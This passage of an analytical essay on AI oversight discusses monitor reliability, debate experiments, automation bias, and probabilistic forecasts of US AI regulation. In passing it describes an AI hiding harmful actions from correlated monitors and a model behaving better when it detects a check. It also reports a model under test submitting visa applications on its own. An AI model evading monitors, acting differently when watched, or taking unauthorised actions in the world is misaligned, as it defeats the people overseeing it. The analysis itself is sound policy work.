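An unreliable monitor can still save a lot of work. Suppose an AI system takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the harmful actions and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. People would have about 10,100 flagged actions to review. At five minutes each, that would take one person about 840 hours, or roughly half a year's work. Reviewing all one million actions would take 52 years.

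The monitor still misses ten harmful actions, and reviewers see about 111 false alarms for every real one, so they may start dismissing alerts out of habit. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more harmful actions through.

Adding a second monitor helps only if it catches harmful actions that the first one misses. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent get past both, but if they miss the same actions, 10 per cent still do. Two models trained on similar data could easily miss the same actions, and a model that deliberately hid its behaviour would look for actions that both overlook. An agency that multiplied the two error rates could therefore greatly underestimate how many harmful actions get past both monitors.

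### Helping a weaker judge

*Scalable oversight* is the study of how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise systems that know more than they do. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two models argue for different answers before a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone. The judge then decides between them. The method relies on the hope that exposing a lie is easier than defending one, so the more honest model should usually win.

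Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate between language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about long stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. Two models read the story and argued for opposite answers. The judge could not read the story and saw only the models' arguments and the passages they quoted, but could trust that a quotation marked as verified came from the story.

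| Judge | Correct without the debate | Correct with the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker language models | 48% | 76% |

Debate eliminated 70 per cent of the human judges' errors and a little over half of the models'. This is encouraging, but the judges' main handicap was that they hadn't read the story, which verified quotations can largely fix. Quotations would do less for a judge who had all the documents but could not understand them, like many judges in the early DNA cases.

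The results are less encouraging when the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play games in which one acted as overseer and the other tried to defeat it. They then estimated how well oversight would work in steps, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, they estimated a success rate of 52 per cent in debate but only 10 per cent in finding back doors hidden in code. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91 per cent. The games simplify real oversight, so the exact rates matter less than the large difference between the two tasks.

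### Approving without checking

Many organisations plan to keep a "human in the loop", a person who reviews an AI system's output before it takes effect. This works only if the reviewer notices mistakes, but people tend to defer to a machine that is usually right, a habit called *automation bias*.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms on a standard scale and showed them a rating for each that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

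| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI's rating was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's rating was wrong. When the rating was correct, the three experience groups were almost equally accurate, so a manager who looked only at those cases would not have seen how much experience mattered. The sample of 27 radiologists was small, and in a hospital they would have had more information about each patient. But an official who approves AI decisions all day may have less training than these radiologists and less time for each decision.

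Automation bias also makes the calculation at the start of this section too optimistic. The examiner who no longer reads the documents still has two hours for judgment, but now bases that judgment on the AI's summary. If the summary omits the one suspicious payment, the examiner will not find it by thinking carefully about the summary. Checking the summary against the documents would catch some omissions, but would take back some of the time saved. An agency that relies on AI summaries for years may also train examiners who have rarely read a full file and do not know what a good summary should contain.

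Some financial regulators now doubt that a human in the loop is the right safeguard. In *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?*, Nassr and Mueller (2026) observe that many find it hard to explain how the idea should work in practice. Human review is difficult because transactions are numerous and fast, and because some models are opaque. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, have suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more.

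Accountability gives a senior manager a reason to have the system reviewed properly, but no way to tell whether the reviewers are any good. The manager could test them by planting known errors among the AI's outputs and counting how many they catch, much as crime laboratories do in blind proficiency tests. The results would also show whether AI had increased competent checking or only the number of approvals.

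## A forecast for AI oversight

Whether overseers keep up with AI depends on how fast their total workload grows compared with the number of overseers and the output of each. Nobody has measured the workload, so a forecast based on these growth rates needs assumptions. A forecast based on the historical lags assumes less about AI, but it is cruder and relies on only six technologies.

### Capacity against load

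Suppose load grows by a fraction g each year, staff by s and output per overseer by o. Each year the ratio of capacity to load then changes by a factor of

(1 + s) × (1 + o) ÷ (1 + g).

At a factor of 1, overseers hold their position. Below 1 they fall further behind every year.

DNA laboratories increased the number of cases they analysed by about 20 per cent a year in the late 1990s. If AI overseers' capacity grows at the same rate, their workload doubles every year, and the two are equal today, capacity will cover 60 per cent of the workload after one year, 36 per cent after two and 22 per cent after three.

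Doubling is not an extreme assumption, since the revenue of leading AI companies, a rough measure of use, grew 4.7-fold in 2025, although the share of uses that someone ought to check may have fallen. The table shows four assumed rates of load growth, and every row assumes that there are just enough overseers for the load at the start. The middle columns use growth rates from earlier cases. The 20 per cent is the DNA laboratories' rate, and the 26 per cent, which doubles a workforce in three years, is about the rate at which technical AI safety research grew from 2022 to 2025. The 8 per cent in the last column is roughly the FDA's rate after 1992.

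| Assumed yearly growth in load | Share of load covered after three years, if capacity grows 20% a year | Yearly rise in output per overseer needed, if staff grow 26% a year | The same, if staff grow 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 3% | 217% | 270% |
| Doubling | 22% | 59% | 85% |
| 50% | 51% | 19% | 39% |
| 20% | 100% | None | 11% |

If output per overseer rises by 59 per cent a year, it will quadruple in three years and grow 16-fold in six. People could then do at most a sixteenth of the work they now do on each case, so AI would have to take over judgment as well as reading.

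An oversight body that starts behind will not catch up if it only grows as fast as its workload. Suppose it needs to do 1,000 checks a year but can do only 500, and both numbers grow by 50 per cent a year. It still does half the checks each year, but the backlog grows by 500 in the first year, 750 in the second and 1,125 in the third. The total is then 2,375 checks, which would take the fourth year's staff about 17 months to clear.

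### From lags to dates

A dated forecast needs events that people could later agree had happened:

- **Agreed standards:** public testing bodies and several developers use the same published method to judge whether a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable, is too dangerous to release.
- **Binding US duty:** a federal law or rule is in force that obliges developers to meet safety standards and gives a named body the power to check.
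- **Adequate capacity:** several years of figures show that checking keeps up with the load from all consequential uses of AI.

One possible starting date for the forecast is 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest and set off the boom in deep learning, though the contest was only a demonstration. The later possible dates are 2016, the year of the Wisconsin risk-score case, and November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

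The median lag to a binding duty was 20.5 years. Counting from the end of 2012, 2016 or 2022, that points to mid-2033, mid-2037 or mid-2043, so the choice of starting year moves the date by up to ten years. The median lag to agreed standards was 12 years, which points to 2024, 2028 or 2034, and the first of those has already passed.

These dates do not account for the time AI has already gone without reaching the milestones. One way to include it is to fit a bell curve to the logarithms of the past lags, which allows for a few very long ones. On the curve for a binding duty, about 8 per cent of lags are shorter than four years and about 25 per cent are shorter than eight. Counting from 2022, AI has already gone four years without a federal duty, which rules out the shortest 8 per cent of lags and leaves the other 92 per cent. Lags of four to eight years make up 17 of those 92 percentage points,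 so the probability of a federal duty by the end of 2030 is 17 ÷ 92, or 18 per cent.

Too few cases reached adequate capacity to fit a curve. The six cases with figures include one success in 199 combined years of observation, or in 145 years if the FDA's years are counted from the fee law of 1992. That is a rate of 0.5 to 0.7 per cent a year. Assuming the rate is constant, the forecast doesn't depend on when AI oversight is taken to have started.

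| Event | By the end of | Clock from 2012 | Clock from 2016 | Clock from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | 2028 | 11% | 12% | 16% |
| | 2030 | 20% | 22% | 28% |
| | 2036 | 40% | 44% | 51% |
| Binding US duty | 2028 | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| | 2030 | 19% | 20% | 18% |
| | 2036 | 40% | 42% | 41% |
| Adequate capacity | 2028 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| | 2030 | 2–3% | 2–3% | 2–3% |
| | 2036 | 5–7% | 5–7% | 5–7% |

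The choice of start date matters much less here than it did for the median dates. An earlier start brings AI closer to the typical lag, but it also means that AI has already taken longer than the quick cases did. For a binding duty, these two effects nearly cancel.

Some of that stability comes from using a smooth curve. A different method treats AI's lag as equally likely to fall in any of the seven intervals below, between and above the six past lags. It gives a 6, 24 or 8 per cent chance of a binding duty by 2030, depending on which clock is used. The figures for adequate capacity are weaker still, because they rest on only one success. A rate of 2 per cent a year is hard to rule out, and it would make the figure for 2036 about 18 per cent.

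### What a crisis changes

Disasters can shorten years of argument to weeks, as when Congress passed its second steamboat law 33 days after the *Henry Clay* burned. But disasters such as the *Moselle* explosion and the financial crisis ended some of the past lags, so those lags already reflect the effect of disasters. Shortening them further to allow for a crisis would count that effect twice, unless AI disasters are likely to come sooner or to persuade legislators more easily.

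The events of 2026 are some evidence that alarm moves legislators to act, though it has not yet produced a law. Representative Lori Trahan backed a draft federal bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Institute for Law & AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September two senators from opposite parties, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressed their leaders for a vote on their own bill. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for acting before the midterm elections "essentially shut". President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*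 (2026).

Voluntary measures came much faster. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In October, a White House task force took its first action after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. In early December, the six companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, four months after the accord. However, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company also sets its own standards, so they would not count as agreed standards.

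A worse crisis could change the odds considerably. As a purely illustrative example, if each year brought a one-in-five chance of an AI disaster serious enough to force a vote, and half of those votes produced a binding duty, disasters alone would give a 34 per cent chance of a duty by the end of 2030, compared with about 20 per cent based on the lags. But a law written in a hurry may not achieve much. The hasty steamboat law of 1838 did little until Congress added detailed standards.

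### What other forecasters expect

Forecasting platforms have asked mostly about new laws. Their earlier forecasts gave these laws low odds and turned out right. In 2024, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a federal AI regulation bill passing before 2026 at 5 per cent (*Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, 2024). In December 2025, forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative answered a similar question with 1 per cent.

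| Question | Probability | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| New federal safety requirement for AI, by law or executive order, in 2026 | 21% (Metaculus), 26% (Manifold) | July and May 2026 |
| Mandatory federal safety checks before 20 January 2029 | 35% (Metaculus) | August 2025 |
| US licence needed to develop frontier models by 2028 | 49% (Manifold) | February 2026 |
| US regulator modelled on the FDA by the end of 2027 | 16% (Manifold) | February 2026 |

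The forecast in Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* is the best supported because it comes from 820 people. But the outcome being forecast is easier to achieve than a binding duty. According to Manifold's copy of the question, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, a requirement to report incidents would be enough. The 35 per cent forecast, shown in Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), also covers executive orders and predates the incidents of 2026.

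Executive action has so far produced only a voluntary scheme. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, invites companies to submit unreleased frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. It also rules out mandatory licensing, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The 49 per cent chance of a licence in Manifold's market *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* therefore looks too high.

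Thinly traded markets deserve even less weight. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* put the chance of a law that could block an unsafe model at 64 per cent before 2028, 69 per cent before 2029 and 66 per cent before 2030. The last two figures are inconsistent, since anything that happens before 2029 also happens before 2030.

None of these questions covers how many people would enforce a law or whether they could keep up. The record of American states suggests they might not have much to enforce under the first federal duty. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state bills up to June 2026, found that modest bills resembling existing industry practice had become law, while the most demanding had failed.

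### Is AI too different from the earlier cases?

Critics could argue that the past lags do not apply to AI, because no earlier technology improved so fast or did so many kinds of work. The EU's experience seems to support them only if the count starts with the release of ChatGPT. The EU's duty on general-purpose models took a little under four years from then, and on the fitted curve only about 8 per cent of technologies come under a binding duty within four years. Counted from 2012, the duty took nearly fourteen years, by which time the curve gives 46 per cent, so AI looks quite ordinary. The comparison also makes AI look faster to come under a duty, because most of the past duties were American federal ones, and the US federal government has not yet created one for AI.

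Unlike a boiler, AI can help with its own oversight, but it also makes the oversight workload grow faster. Because these features have opposite effects on the forecast, the objection that AI is unusual is a better reason to widen the forecast than to move it up or down.

### Fewer companies to watch

A handful of companies build the most capable models, and nuclear inspectors have shown that a regulator can keep resident staff at a small number of sites. Assuming each of the six companies in the White House accord needed 50 evaluators, the total would be 300. That fits the hundreds that Stein and colleagues suggested for a large jurisdiction, and Britain's institute hired more than 100 technical staff in about two years. Regulators could therefore be ready to oversee frontier developers much sooner than they could oversee every court, bank and hospital that uses the models.

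Having few firms to oversee is not enough for effective oversight. Fifteen dealers handled much of the American trade in derivatives, but federal agencies had no power to examine eight of them. Evaluators also need independence. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026).

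The number of developers may not stay small either. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years. At the fastest, it would need about three in two years, and no inspectorate could monitor everyone who owned three chips. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so a dangerous model could also spread well beyond its developer if anyone leaked or published it.

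### Oversight without matching capability

Oversight can also be useful without keeping pace with everything AI does. All copies of a model have the same faults, so inspectors can learn a lot from a sample. If a fault appears once in 1,000 uses, a random sample of about 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of containing it, whether the model handles a million cases a year or a billion. For common faults, the inspection workload grows with the number of models and the kinds of work they do rather than with the number of uses. This makes the slower rows of the first table more plausible.

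Sampling works badly for rare disasters. Catching a fault that appears once in a million uses requires about three million checks. Sampling also fails if inspectors cannot recognise the fault, or if a model behaves better whenever it detects a check. A regulator could reasonably aim to sample ordinary uses well and check nearly all of the most dangerous ones, but it would need standards to tell the two apart.

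### The adjusted forecast

The next table adjusts the historical lags for what was known in early December 2026. The adjusted figures are judgments, and another forecaster could defend quite different ones.

| Event | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards for evaluating frontier models | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| Binding duty in the United States | 15% | 40% | 75% |
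| Adequate capacity, frontier developers only | Under 1% | 10% | 35% |
| Adequate capacity, all consequential AI | Under 1% | 4% | 15% |

The biggest adjustment is to the binding duty. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three serious bills and expect Democrats to take control of Congress in January 2027. But only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and a president who opposes regulation can veto bills until January 2029. Most of that Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passes, so Congress would have to pass it by mid-2027 for them to be in force by the end of 2028. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not count, because it lacks binding standards.

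Standards will advance less, because the obstacle is partly scientific. The new auditors will need standards to audit against, which should encourage companies to agree on methods, but a method agreed for one generation of models may not work on the next.

The 2028 figures for adequate capacity are tiny partly because the definition requires several years of data that hardly anyone collects. The later figures are higher than the historical rate because AI may raise overseers' output more than any earlier tool did. But if load doubles every year, even 15 per cent by 2036 is optimistic.

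### Will governments still be able to act?

The lags measure how long overseers take to arrive. Using them to forecast AI oversight assumes that overseers will still be able to do something useful by then. That was true of cars, which governments cleaned up decades late. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers whether it will be true of AI and lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain it. The paper rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

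| Reversibility | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods, creating or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | Losing track of AI chips, society coming to depend on AI |
| Reversible | AI companies' political influence, states refusing inspections |

Creating a dangerous model is hard to undo because a government cannot prove to its rivals that it has deleted every copy. Training already involves many copies on many chips, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

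Barnett gives no probabilities and argues that nobody knows where the points of no return are. The paper therefore recommends acting early on measures that cost relatively little, such as tracking chips, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and placing resident inspectors inside them. The analysis centers on strict limits on computing power, and Barnett concedes that it applies less to governments that would accept weaker assurance from liability or company reports. Still, if even some of the irreversible changes are likely within a decade, a typical 20-year lag before a binding duty takes effect would do far more harm with AI than it did with derivatives.

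### Slowing development

If capacity cannot grow fast enough, governments could instead slow the growth of the load. If the load doubled every two years rather than every year, and capacity still grew by 20 per cent a year, overseers would cover 61 per cent of the load after three years instead of 22 per cent. Their tests would also stay useful for longer.

If AI development slowed, people would still find new uses for existing models, so the oversight load would keep growing. Suppose the load doubles each year because use grows by 60 per cent and each check takes 25 per cent longer. A complete halt to new models would stop only the increase in checking time. After three years, capacity would have fallen to 42 per cent of load, compared with 22 per cent without the halt, which is still far from enough.

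Timing matters even more than the size of the slowdown, which is the strongest argument for slowing down before the need is obvious. If governments froze the whole load while capacity still matched it, they would have no gap to close. If they waited three years, capacity would have fallen to 22 per cent of the load, and overseers, growing in number by 20 per cent a year, would need more than eight years to catch up.

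A slowdown itself needs oversight. Under the regime Barnett describes, states would ban training above a set amount of computing power, move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and inspect each other's compliance. To last more than a few months, the regime would also have to limit research, because better methods would otherwise make the ban obsolete. Barnett cites American and Soviet inspections of each other's nuclear sites as a precedent for rivals accepting intrusive checks, but thinks leaders are unlikely to accept them for AI today. The biologists' pause of 1974 held without any of these measures, but their field was much smaller and had little money at stake.

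Slowing AI could also hurt people by postponing treatments and other benefits, just as slow drug review kept patients waiting for medicines. It would postpone better tools for overseers too. The extra time would be wasted unless somebody used it to train inspectors and settle standards.

The idea still has political support. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until federal safety rules are in place, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). A poll that Hashim and colleagues' newsletter published in December found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

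The SAFE AI Act is a narrower version. It would let the government cap how fast companies' capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight of their work, which Hashim and colleagues say could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The cap would target a main cause of the recent acceleration, and inspectors could begin with a few companies instead of every large data centre in the world. It would not bind developers abroad, and it would work only if inspectors could measure capabilities well enough to know when a company had exceeded it.
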